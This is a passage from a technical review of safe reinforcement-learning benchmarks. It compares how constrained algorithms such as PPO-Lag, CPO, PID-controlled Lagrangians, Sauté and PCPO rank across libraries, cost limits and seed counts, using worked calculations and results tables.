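Training length has a large effect on reward. OmniSafe's documentation gives separate settings for runs of 1 million and 10 million steps. With the Humanoid robot, its PPO agent earned 1,106 in the comparison above, which probably used the shorter runs, and 9,116 in the main results, which used 10 million steps. Normalised reward therefore depends on which PPO baseline a researcher divides by. TRPO-Lag's reward of 6,551 with this robot is 72% of the higher PPO reward but almost six times the lower one.

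Short training can also make an agent appear safe. OmniSafe's developers noticed that, when trained for 1 million steps, their algorithms that reuse stored experience never violated the Humanoid robot's speed limit. They suspected that the robot hadn't yet learned to run properly, so they reported results after 3 million steps instead.

Spoor and colleagues' experiments showed that the multiplier's settings also matter. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* warns users about the starting value and the learning rate. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods* sets these at 0.001 and 0.035, respectively.

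Two programs can share these numbers and still behave differently. Suppose the first batch has an average cost of 50 and the limit is 25. The plain update gives:

0.001 + 0.035 × (50 − 25) = 0.876

SafePO's single-agent methods use the Adam optimiser, whose first step is about as large as the learning rate regardless of the excess. The multiplier therefore rises to only 0.036, about a twenty-fourth of the 0.876 it reaches under the plain update. With a steady excess, Adam would need about 25 updates, or 500,000 simulated steps, to reach that value. SafePO's MAPPO-Lag uses plain gradient steps instead, with a learning rate of 0.78.

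The same name can also refer to different methods. For example, FSRL's "PPOLagrangian" uses PID control. A paper that reports results for "PPO-Lagrangian" therefore needs to name the library too.

A new environment version changes scores by definition if it changes the speed threshold or the robot. If two groups use the same release of Safety-Gymnasium, the physics engine is unlikely to explain a difference in their scores, because Ji and colleagues require exactly MuJoCo 2.3.0.

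### Suspected causes

Many documented differences between programs might affect scores, but the documentation doesn't measure their effects. One difference is whether the code rescales observations. SourcePulse's *safety-starter-agents*, a summary of OpenAI's code, describes a version of PPO that doesn't normalise observations or rewards and, unlike common versions, stops updating early under some conditions. A humanoid robot's observations combine quantities of very different sizes, such as joint angles and forces, which can make it hard to train a network on them without rescaling. This could explain why three different algorithms barely learned to make the humanoid run in OpenAI's code. Testing this explanation would require switching normalisation on in that code and changing nothing else.

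Programs may also scale cost advantages differently before multiplying them by λ and subtracting them from reward advantages. With λ = 1, reward and cost have equal weight if the program first rescales both advantages to the same spread, but cost dominates if the program leaves them unscaled and cost advantages vary ten times as much as reward advantages. The multiplier would eventually adjust in either case, but the agent's policy would develop differently during training.

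Another possible cause is how each program measures the cost it compares with the limit. SafePO updates the multiplier from the total cost of finished episodes. The Lagrangian baselines in the code for CVPO, an algorithm that reuses old experience, use an estimate of future cost instead. According to the code's README, as reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, this follows OpenAI's version of SAC. FSRL also has Lagrangian versions of SAC and DDPG, but describes their multiplier as "on-policy", meaning it is updated from cost measured with the current policy.

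An estimate of future cost usually includes a discount factor, so its scale differs from that of an episode total. Suppose an agent is unsafe in 2.5% of steps in a 1,000-step episode. The undiscounted cost is 25. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expected future cost is only about 2.5:

0.025 × 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 2.5

A programmer who forgot to convert the limit would therefore allow ten times as many unsafe steps. There is no evidence that any of these libraries contains this mistake. But even a correct conversion depends on episode length, which is one reason the CVPO developers give for keeping that length fixed. They let episodes end only at the step limit and changed how much time each simulated step covers. If a step covers twice as much time, a robot crosses the same hazard in half as many steps and incurs half the cost. Scores from that version of the tasks are therefore not comparable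 with scores from the original.

RL-Safety-Algorithms may have done poorly because its developer built it for other tasks. He tested and benchmarked its algorithms in Bullet-Safety-Gym, according to the *RL Safety Algorithms* GitHub page, and *Bullet-Safety-Gym* reports experiments with five policy-gradient algorithms in that suite. Its episodes are shorter, so settings that worked there may be wrong for a 1,000-step episode of PointGoal1. That could explain CPO's low reward in this library, but TRPO-Lag from the same library met the limit on all four navigation tasks.

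The last possible explanation is programming errors. In Safety CLI's change log, the correction to Simmer is labelled "simmer, PID". If the correction also affected PID control in other algorithms, it might explain the gap between the two versions of CPPO-PID on CarGoal1. But Simmer has its own PID controller, so the label may refer only to that. For Safety-Gymnasium itself, users had filed 22 reports by the time of the project record, and the developers labelled 16 of them as questions and three as bugs.

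Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, writes that small implementation choices can decide whether a reinforcement learning algorithm converges. He considers it essential that researchers release their code and document settings, seeds and data preparation. SafePO and OmniSafe do much of this, so outsiders can partly trace the differences between them. To separate the suspected causes, researchers would still have to change one choice at a time within a single program.

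### What three to five seeds can establish

Some differences in scores come from chance. Two runs of the same program with different seeds start from different network weights and face different layouts, so they end with different policies. Ji and colleagues compare libraries over three seeds, and OmniSafe's published script uses five.

The scores give a clue to the number of runs, because whole-number costs averaged over 30 episodes are multiples of 1/30. The costs of all eight safe algorithms on CarButton1 in SafePO fit this pattern, which suggests three runs with ten test episodes each. The AntGoal1 costs are multiples of 1/20, which suggests only two runs. In OmniSafe, the costs for CPO and TRPO-Lag on all eight navigation tasks are consistent with five runs. Three of CPPO-PID's costs are consistent only with three, so rows in the same table may come from different numbers of runs.

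The precision of an average depends on the spread between runs. On PointGoal1 in OmniSafe, CPO has an average cost of 28.84 (standard deviation 7.76) and TRPO-Lag has 22.98 (standard deviation 8.45). The next table assumes a standard deviation of 8 between runs. The second column gives the margin of error of a 95% confidence interval for average cost. The third gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at the same 95% level, if every run met the limit.

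| Runs | Margin of error | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±19.9 | 63% |
| 5 | ±9.9 | 45% |
| 10 | ±5.7 | 26% |
| 30 | ±3.0 | 10% |

With five runs, CPO's true average cost could plausibly be from about 19 to 38, so these runs don't show whether it exceeds the limit of 25. They also don't show that TRPO-Lag is safer than CPO on this task. The difference of 5.9 is only slightly larger than its standard error of 5.1, and reliably detecting a difference that large would take about 30 runs of each algorithm.

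Large differences take far fewer runs to detect. On CarButton1, TRPO had an average cost of 343 (standard deviation 25) and TRPO-Lag had 38 (standard deviation 32), so five runs are enough to show that the multiplier reduces cost. Five runs are also enough to show that CPO earns more reward than PCPO with the Ant robot on the velocity task. CPO earned 3,099 and PCPO earned 2,257, both with standard deviations of no more than 80.

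The difference between the two versions of CPPO-PID on CarGoal1 is probably real too. OmniSafe's average cost is 30.66 with a standard deviation of 7.53, and SafePO's is 61.71. If SafePO's score comes from three runs with a similar spread, the gap is more than five standard errors. But SafePO's paper gives no standard deviations, so one very bad run could also have produced the gap.

CPO had a lower cost in SafePO than in OpenAI's code on all ten tasks. If the two versions were equally safe, one of them would have the lower cost on all ten only about once in 500 comparisons, so chance is an unlikely explanation, even with few seeds and no standard deviations. Chance is harder to rule out for PPO-Lag on PointGoal1, where OpenAI's version did better on both reward and cost, because that result covers one task and a few seeds.

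An average over seeds can also misrepresent how a method fails. If OmniSafe's figures for TRPO-Lag with the Humanoid robot come from five runs, an average cost of 59.56 with a standard deviation of 117 is possible only if one run accounts for most of the cost. Four runs with a cost near 1 and one near 294 would fit almost exactly. TRPO-Lag would then have met the limit in four of five runs, rather than regularly running too fast for about 60 steps per episode. Someone choosing one trained policy for a real robot would want to know how often such a run occurs, but five runs are too few to tell. With one failure in five, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from less than 1% to about 70%.

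## Which algorithm rankings held in later tests, 2024 to 2026

By 2023, published comparisons supported four rough claims: Lagrangian methods beat CPO, PID control stabilizes the Lagrangian method, Sauté is a safe choice, and projection methods such as PCPO are safer than CPO but get less reward. Most of the evidence came from tests that used simulated robots, a cost limit of 25 and a few related code libraries. Later comparisons changed the code, the tasks or the limit.

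### CRAX: new code and ten seeds

*CRAX* presents a suite that runs both the physics and the learning on a GPU. Its top speed was 25 to 180 times that of Safety-Gymnasium on three tasks the two suites share. Its developers, at Eindhoven University of Technology, wrote their own versions of seven safe algorithms and did not propose a new one. They trained each algorithm for 500 million steps per task with ten seeds, which took about two weeks on one GPU. They estimate that the same training in Safety-Gymnasium would have taken close to a year.

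The suite has eight tasks at three levels each, with a cost limit of 25. The Point robot does versions of Goal, Circle and Push. A humanoid has to stay below a speed limit in one task and crouch under a low ceiling in another. A six-legged robot walks while keeping certain feet off the ground, a two-legged walker steps between hazards, and a robot arm reaches for a target without crossing hazards.

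The table shows counts over the 24 combinations of task and level. PPOCost and PPOPID are the HASARD methods of the same names. CRPO takes a step to raise reward when cost is within the limit and to lower cost otherwise. The last column shows how often each algorithm earned the most reward among those with a cost below 25.

| Algorithm | Cost below 25 | Cost up to 27.5 | Cost up to 27.5, with at least half of PPO's reward | Best reward |
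|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| PPOCost | 12 | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| PPO-Lag | 23 | 24 | 9 | 2 |
| PPOPID | 19 | 24 | 10 | 1 |
| Sauté | 6 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| P3O | 17 | 22 | 11 | 8 |
| FOCOPS | 20 | 23 | 9 | 6 |
| CRPO | 14 | 21 | 10 | 3 |

*CRAX* names P3O and FOCOPS as the strongest baselines because they earned the best reward most often. The fourth column gives little support for ranking them above the others. If success allows a 10% tolerance on cost and requires at least half of PPO's reward, five algorithms each succeed 9 to 11 times, though on different tasks. All nine of FOCOPS's successes are on Goal, Push and the robot arm, and it barely learned to walk.

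Some of the best-reward counts are also weak. One of P3O's eight best rewards is only 0.1, on the hardest six-legged task, where no algorithm that stayed within the limit learned to walk. The Point Goal scores may come from two versions of the task. Level 2 has smaller goals and adds solid obstacles, and five algorithms, including PPO, earned less there than at level 1. But Sauté, P3O and FOCOPS earned almost twice as much at level 2 as at level 1, and FOCOPS earned more than twice as much as PPO there.

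This suite's version of P3O also differs slightly from the 2022 original. It raises its penalty by a tenth when cost is over the limit and lowers it by a tenth when cost is under, so it behaves partly like a Lagrangian method.

A setting unrelated to safety changed the order on Point Push. PPO limits how far one update can change the probability of an action, and the developers' default limit, called the clip, was 0.3. They tried other values over three seeds and 300 million steps:

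| Algorithm | Reward / cost, clip 0.3 | Reward / cost, clip 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | 25.3 / 24.6 | 81.2 / 24.9 |
| PPOPID | 31.4 / 25.2 | 81.4 / 25.1 |
| P3O | 34.0 / 25.3 | 82.1 / 25.9 |

FOCOPS, which doesn't use the clip, earned a reward of 50.3 with its default settings, so it leads by a wide margin when the other algorithms use one clip value and comes last when they use the other. At a clip value of 0.1, the three ways of handling cost also give nearly the same reward.

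The developers measured how many seeds a comparison needs by training every algorithm 20 times on the eight level 1 tasks. The 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the average score with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. Three seeds could also understate the uncertainty. On Point Push and the robot arm, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20 because the first three happened to have similar scores.

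In one further experiment, PPO-Lag adapted to limits of 15, 25 and 35 on every task, but lost more reward when the limit fell by 10 than it gained when the limit rose by 10. In another, agents using camera images did worse with an outside view than with a camera on the robot, and none learned to push the block from the outside view.

### SafeOR-Gym: factories and power grids

*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) replaces robot tasks with nine environments from operations research, the study of how to plan and schedule complex work. In one, the agent switches five power generators on and off and sets their output for each hour of a day. In others, it orders stock for a supply chain, schedules compressor maintenance, or blends raw materials into products that meet quality limits. The cost signal counts violations such as overfilled stores and generators that change output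 too fast.

Most of the test problems contain no randomness, so the optimisation program Gurobi can compute the best possible reward under all the constraints. In Safety Gym's tasks, researchers can compare an agent only with other agents. Ramanujam and colleagues call a problem solved to reasonable optimality if an agent comes within 35% of the best reward and keeps its cost below 25. On five of the eight problems in their main comparison, at least one algorithm met this standard. The exceptions were blending and the two production-scheduling problems.

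The proposed explanation for the failures is sudden jumps in what the agent is allowed to do. For example, a production step with a minimum batch size doesn't run at all if the stock falls slightly short of that minimum. Algorithms that improve a policy in small steps work best when small changes have small effects.

The next table shows counts of results over the eight problems. An algorithm is Pareto-efficient if no other algorithm has both a higher reward and a lower cost.

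| Algorithm | Within the limit | Pareto-efficient | Best overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lag | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| CPO | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| FOCOPS | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| P3O | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| CRPO | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| SAC-Lag | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| SAC with PID control | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| DDPG-Lag | 1 | 1 | 0 |

P3O had the best reward most often in *CRAX* but was never best on these problems. On four of them, including blending and stock ordering, its cost also differed greatly between training and testing.

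The last column needs caution, because the score behind it ignores the limit. Ramanujam and colleagues rescale reward and cost to between 0 and 1 within each problem and combine them:

S = α·reward − (1 − α)·cost

The paper calls an algorithm best if it has the highest S over the widest range of α. Suppose three algorithms have costs of 20, 40 and 10,000. Rescaling turns the first two into 0 and 0.002, so a clear violation of the limit almost disappears. The paper acknowledges that the rescaling can favour algorithms with high reward. Counting the problems on which an algorithm stays within the limit avoids this fault.

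### SB-TRPO: a cost limit of zero

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that a cost limit of 25 makes no sense when any violation is a catastrophe, such as a robot hitting a person. They tested ten SafePO algorithms, each with a cost limit of 0, and their own new algorithm on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Each run took 20 million steps, and each result averages five seeds.

SB-TRPO softens CPO's recovery step, which ignores reward to lower cost as fast as possible. It asks for only a fixed share β of that reduction and uses the rest of the step to gain reward. It computes the best reward step Δ_r and the best cost step Δ_c, then mixes them:

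Δ = (1 − μ)·Δ_r + μ·Δ_c

The weight μ is the smallest value that gives the required cost reduction. Suppose the cost step would lower cost by 6 and the reward step would raise it by 2. With β = 0.75, the update has to lower cost by 4.5, so μ = (2 + 4.5) / (2 + 6), or about 0.81. For problems with finitely many states and actions, Wagner and colleagues prove that exact updates of this kind reach the lowest possible cost and the highest reward available at that cost. The proof does not cover the approximate version they tested.

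The table gives reward and cost for six of the eleven algorithms. All the navigation tasks are at level 2.

| Task | SB-TRPO | PPO-Lag | CPPO-PID | TRPO-Lag | CPO | PCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle2 | 7.5 / 0.3 | 8.7 / 22 | 1.3 / 27 | 13 / 18 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 12 / 4.4 |
| PointPush2 | 0.4 / 8.0 | −0.5 / 27 | −3.4 / 13 | −0.7 / 9.3 | −1.6 / 5.8 | −1.4 / 14 |
| CarPush2 | 0.5 / 14 | −0.2 / 34 | −1.0 / 34 | −0.2 / 6.3 | −1.4 / 4.2 | −0.6 / 17 |
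| PointGoal2 | 2.4 / 18 | 2.8 / 42 | −2.3 / 17 | 0.1 / 17 | −1.5 / 9.3 | −1.6 / 18 |
| CarGoal2 | 2.1 / 18 | 2.6 / 54 | −0.8 / 23 | 0.3 / 16 | −0.9 / 13 | −1.0 / 17 |
| Hopper velocity | 860 / 0.0 | 890 / 2.9 | 1,000 / 0.1 | 160 / 2.1 | 880 / 0.0 | 750 / 3.9 |
| Swimmer velocity | 49 / 0.9 | 40 / 6.5 | 0.7 / 0.0 | 21 / 6.3 | −3.8 / 0.0 | −8.2 / 73 |

No algorithm came close to zero cost on the Goal and Push tasks. SB-TRPO completed 66% to 79% of episodes on these tasks without a violation, but it earned little reward. It scored 2.4 on PointGoal2, while unconstrained PPO scores about 26 on the easier PointGoal1.

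SB-TRPO still offers the best balance of reward and safety on most of these tasks, but it had an advantage in the comparison. Wagner and colleagues tried several values for its β parameter, but ran the other algorithms with SafePO's default settings, which SafePO's designers had used with a cost limit of 25. Even so, P3O did better on Swimmer, with a reward of 110 at a cost of 0.2. The comparison is more useful for ranking the older algorithms against each other, since Wagner and colleagues have less reason to favour any of them.

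### Lagrangian methods against CPO

*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) cites the 2019 ranking as evidence that simple first-order methods can match or beat trust-region methods such as CPO. The 2019 results support that only for CPO, because TRPO-Lag also uses a trust region and did about as well as PPO-Lag.

Later tests at a limit of 25 mostly show that Lagrangian methods are safer than CPO, but the margin depends on the Lagrangian method. On Safety-Gymnasium's navigation tasks, PPO-Lag met the limit more often than CPO, but TRPO-Lag did not. In SafeOR-Gym, TRPO-Lag met the limit on five problems and CPO on four. DDPG-Lag and SAC-Lag, which add a Lagrange multiplier to algorithms that reuse old experience, did worse than CPO. GUARD's results and the tests with several agents in one body also support the finding that Lagrangian methods are safer.

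The safety ranking reverses when the cost limit is 0. In Wagner and colleagues' tests, CPO had a lower cost than both Lagrangian methods on all seven tasks. On PointGoal2, it completed 86% of episodes without a violation, compared with 79% for TRPO-Lag and 47% for PPO-Lag. But its reward was negative on five of the seven tasks, which on the Goal tasks means the robot ended up further from its goals. CPO was clearly the best of the three only on Hopper, where it had almost as much reward as PPO-Lag and no cost.

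CPO's rule for violations explains both the low cost and the low reward. With a cost limit of 0, almost any policy violates the constraint, so CPO spends much of its training lowering cost and ignoring reward. Wagner and colleagues illustrate the effect with a small decision problem. An agent can enter a state that gives a reward, where it has one safe action and one unsafe action. The best policy enters and then acts safely. CPO never makes the agent more likely to enter, because entering brings some risk as long as the agent might choose the unsafe action. If the agent starts with a 50% chance of entering, it can never earn more than half of the available reward.

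Measurements from training on CarCircle2 are consistent with this account. CPO's updates were mostly perpendicular to the direction that raises reward, or pointed away from it. SB-TRPO's updates were mostly at 60 to 70 degrees to that direction, so they raised reward while lowering cost.

Wagner and colleagues also reran CPO and TRPO-Lag with a limit of 15, using the same code and tasks. The table gives the share of episodes without any violation:

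| Task | CPO, limit 0 | CPO, limit 15 | TRPO-Lag, limit 0 | TRPO-Lag, limit 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle2 | 99% | 54% | 81% | 44% |
| PointPush2 | 77% | 61% | 78% | 64% |
| PointGoal2 | 86% | 69% | 79% | 82% |
| Swimmer velocity | 99% | 0% | 33% | 0% |

On PointGoal2, CPO was safer at a limit of 0 and TRPO-Lag at a limit of 15. This reversal is plausible but not certain, given only five seeds and standard deviations of 5 to 11 percentage points. CPO's drop on CarCircle2 is much larger than the variation between runs. The Swimmer figures are low because an agent allowed to exceed the speed threshold for 15 steps does so in nearly every episode.

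The claim therefore holds when some violations are acceptable, though by a small margin for TRPO-Lag. If no violations are acceptable, CPO is usually safer, but mostly because it stops doing the task. CPO, PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag all failed the earlier cart-pole test with a limit of 0.

### PID control during and after training

PID control seems to make training steadier. *CRAX* measures the average amount by which cost exceeded the limit over a whole training run, counting steps within the limit as zero. By this measure, PPOPID had less excess than PPO-Lag on every level 1 task where either exceeded the limit. This is the best independent evidence for PID control, because the suite's developers wrote their own code and used ten seeds. The training curves from OmniSafe and Safety-Gymnasium also suggest that PID control steadies training.

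Finished policies trained with PID control of the Lagrange multiplier show no advantage over those trained with the standard Lagrangian update. Over the 24 combinations of task and level in CRAX, PPO-Lag earned more reward in 12 and PPOPID in 11, with one tie. PPO-Lag met the safety limit more often, although PPOPID exceeded it by only 0.2 to 1.5 in its five misses. In SafeOR-Gym, SAC with PID control met the limit on one problem and SAC-Lag on two. In the SafePO and OmniSafe results, PPO with PID control met the limit less often than PPO-Lag on navigation tasks.

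With a cost limit of 0, PID control made PPO more cautious. In Wagner and colleagues' table, CPPO-PID had lower cost than PPO-Lag on five of seven tasks and lower reward on six. The main exception is HASARD, where PPOPID's final policies were mostly better than PPO-Lag's.

The gains probably account for some of these differences. In *CRAX*'s settings, the running sum of past excesses cannot exceed 1 and its gain is 0.01, so it adds at most 0.01 to the multiplier. The multiplier therefore depends almost entirely on the current excess and falls to nearly zero once cost is within the limit. A controller like this tends to settle slightly above its target, which fits PPOPID's narrow misses. When the developers cut the proportional gain from 10 to 1, cost on Point Goal rose from 25.1 to 28.3, as expected from this explanation, but cost on Point Push fell from 25.2 to 23.5.

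Belouadah and colleagues designed their algorithm, CSPO, to correct the same delay in the multiplier without a controller. Let g be the predicted excess over the limit and ∇g its gradient, whose length measures how steeply cost changes with the policy. CSPO weights cost by:

λ + α·max(0, g) / (‖∇g‖² + ε)

The constant α is the share of the excess that an update should remove, and ε prevents division by zero. Like a proportional term, the addition responds at once and disappears when the agent is safe. It also gets smaller as the slope gets steeper. With an excess of 10, it adds about 2.5α if the gradient has length 2, but only 0.1α if the gradient has length 10. On a steep slope, a small change in the policy removes the excess, so a strong correction would overshoot.

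Belouadah and colleagues prove that the addition doesn't change which policies solve the constrained problem. They report that CSPO recovers from violations faster and earns more reward within the constraint than Lagrangian and penalty methods on navigation and locomotion tasks. They also propose measuring how long an algorithm takes to return to safety, how much reward it keeps while doing so and how often it violates the limit during training. These measures would show the benefit of PID control, which is mostly not visible in final scores. The evidence that CSPO is better still needs confirmation from a group without a method of its own in the comparison.

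### Sauté and its shrinking budget

In OmniSafe's tables, Sauté met the cost limit on more navigation tasks than PPO-Lag did. In CRAX, Sauté met the limit in only six of 24 cases and usually behaved much like unconstrained PPO. On Point Goal level 1, for example, Sauté had a reward of 33.9 and a cost of 94, while PPO had a reward of 36.6 and a cost of 100.

A single setting may explain much of this. Sauté divides the remaining budget by a discount factor at every step, and the factor is 0.99 in CRAX. An unspent budget therefore grows by about 1% per step. If the budget starts at 25, it grows by about 0.25 per step, so the agent can be unsafe in one step out of four without ever running out. For an episode of T steps with evenly spread cost, the total it can spend is:

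25·T·(1 − 0.99) / (1 − 0.99^T)

The formula gives a total budget of 250 for the 1,000 steps of Point Goal and 500 for the 2,000 steps of the humanoid's speed task. All 24 of Sauté's average costs in CRAX are below these totals. On the speed task at level 1, Sauté's cost was 480.5, while PPO's was 1,153. On Point Goal, even unconstrained PPO would stay within the budget at every level, so the budget did not constrain Sauté there. To match an ordinary limit of 25 in a 1,000-step episode, the discounted budget would have to start at about 2.5.

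The developers' own tests of the setting fit this explanation:

| Discount factor | Point Goal, reward / cost | Point Push, reward / cost | Robot arm, reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 36.9 / 99.8 | 54.7 / 84.5 | 194.4 / 102.2 |
| 0.99 | 34.6 / 93.6 | 16.6 / 48.4 | 24.8 / 12.1 |
| 0.999 | −0.6 / 0.2 | −5.1 / 4.0 | 34.4 / 11.4 |

At 0.999, the budget hardly grows, and Sauté keeps its cost very low on all three tasks but earns almost no reward on Goal and Push. Sauté had the same weakness in OmniSafe.

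Sauté's results also varied widely. With the same settings on Point Push, its average cost was 48.4 over the three runs in this table and 244.3 over the ten runs in the main comparison. In HASARD, it exceeded the limit by far less. Sauté can be very safe, as it was in its designers' own experiments, but using it doesn't guarantee safety. A user still has to check that the budget matches the intended limit and that the agent still does something useful.

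### PCPO and other projection methods

The fourth claim has the least independent support. OmniSafe's case study is consistent with it, but "Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization", which introduced PCPO, reported more reward than earlier methods, not less. In Safety-Gymnasium, PCPO met the limit on only one more navigation task than CPO, although it earned less reward on the velocity tasks.

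With a cost limit of 0, PCPO was less safe than CPO, with a higher cost on all seven tasks in Wagner and colleagues' table. It earned more reward than CPO on three tasks and less on four, so it did not clearly gain from the extra risk. On Swimmer it moved backwards and still had a cost of 73.

A likely reason is that PCPO has no recovery step. With a cost limit of 0, the policy is nearly always over the limit. CPO then uses the whole step to lower cost, while PCPO still steps towards higher reward before it corrects for cost.

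CUP has the same two stages, but on both Goal tasks in the same tests it had the highest reward of the eleven algorithms and also the highest cost, at about 110. So projection methods aren't all cautious. The claim that they are fits PCPO at a cost limit of 25, but even there the difference in reward is clearer than the difference in safety.

### Shared code behind the evidence

Several of these comparisons are not fully independent, because the same Peking University group wrote both SafePO, which Wagner and colleagues used, and OmniSafe, which Ramanujam and colleagues used. A fault in that group's implementation of CPO or PCPO could therefore affect the results in Safety-Gymnasium, SafeOR-Gym and the zero-limit tests. Apart from Yang and colleagues' original experiments, all the evidence on PCPO above comes from these two libraries.

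The CRAX results come from separate code, but Tristan Tomilin led the work on both CRAX and HASARD, so their agreement about Sauté is not confirmation from two unrelated groups. CRAX does provide a useful check on PPO-Lag, because its developers trained their own version and OmniSafe's on nearly identical speed-limit tasks with the Ant robot, using ten seeds each. Both versions reached a reward of about 3,000, with cost oscillating around 25, but the CRAX version took about half as many steps.

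The table sets the evidence for each claim side by side, with the differences that most plausibly explain the disagreements:

| Claim | Results that agree | Results that disagree | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian methods beat CPO | Safety Gym; Safety-Gymnasium, for PPO-Lag; SafeOR-Gym, for TRPO-Lag | Wagner and colleagues: CPO was safer, but usually earned little or nothing | limit of 25 or 0; base algorithm |
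| PID control steadies the Lagrangian method | training in CRAX, OmniSafe and Safety-Gymnasium; finished policies in HASARD | finished policies in Safety-Gymnasium, OmniSafe and SafeOR-Gym were no better | training or final scores; gains |
| Sauté is a safe choice | its designers' tests; OmniSafe, mostly with little reward | CRAX; HASARD | discounting of the budget; tasks; code |
| PCPO is safer than CPO but earns less | OmniSafe; Safety-Gymnasium, on reward more than safety | Wagner and colleagues: PCPO had more cost on every task | limit of 25 or 0; task level |
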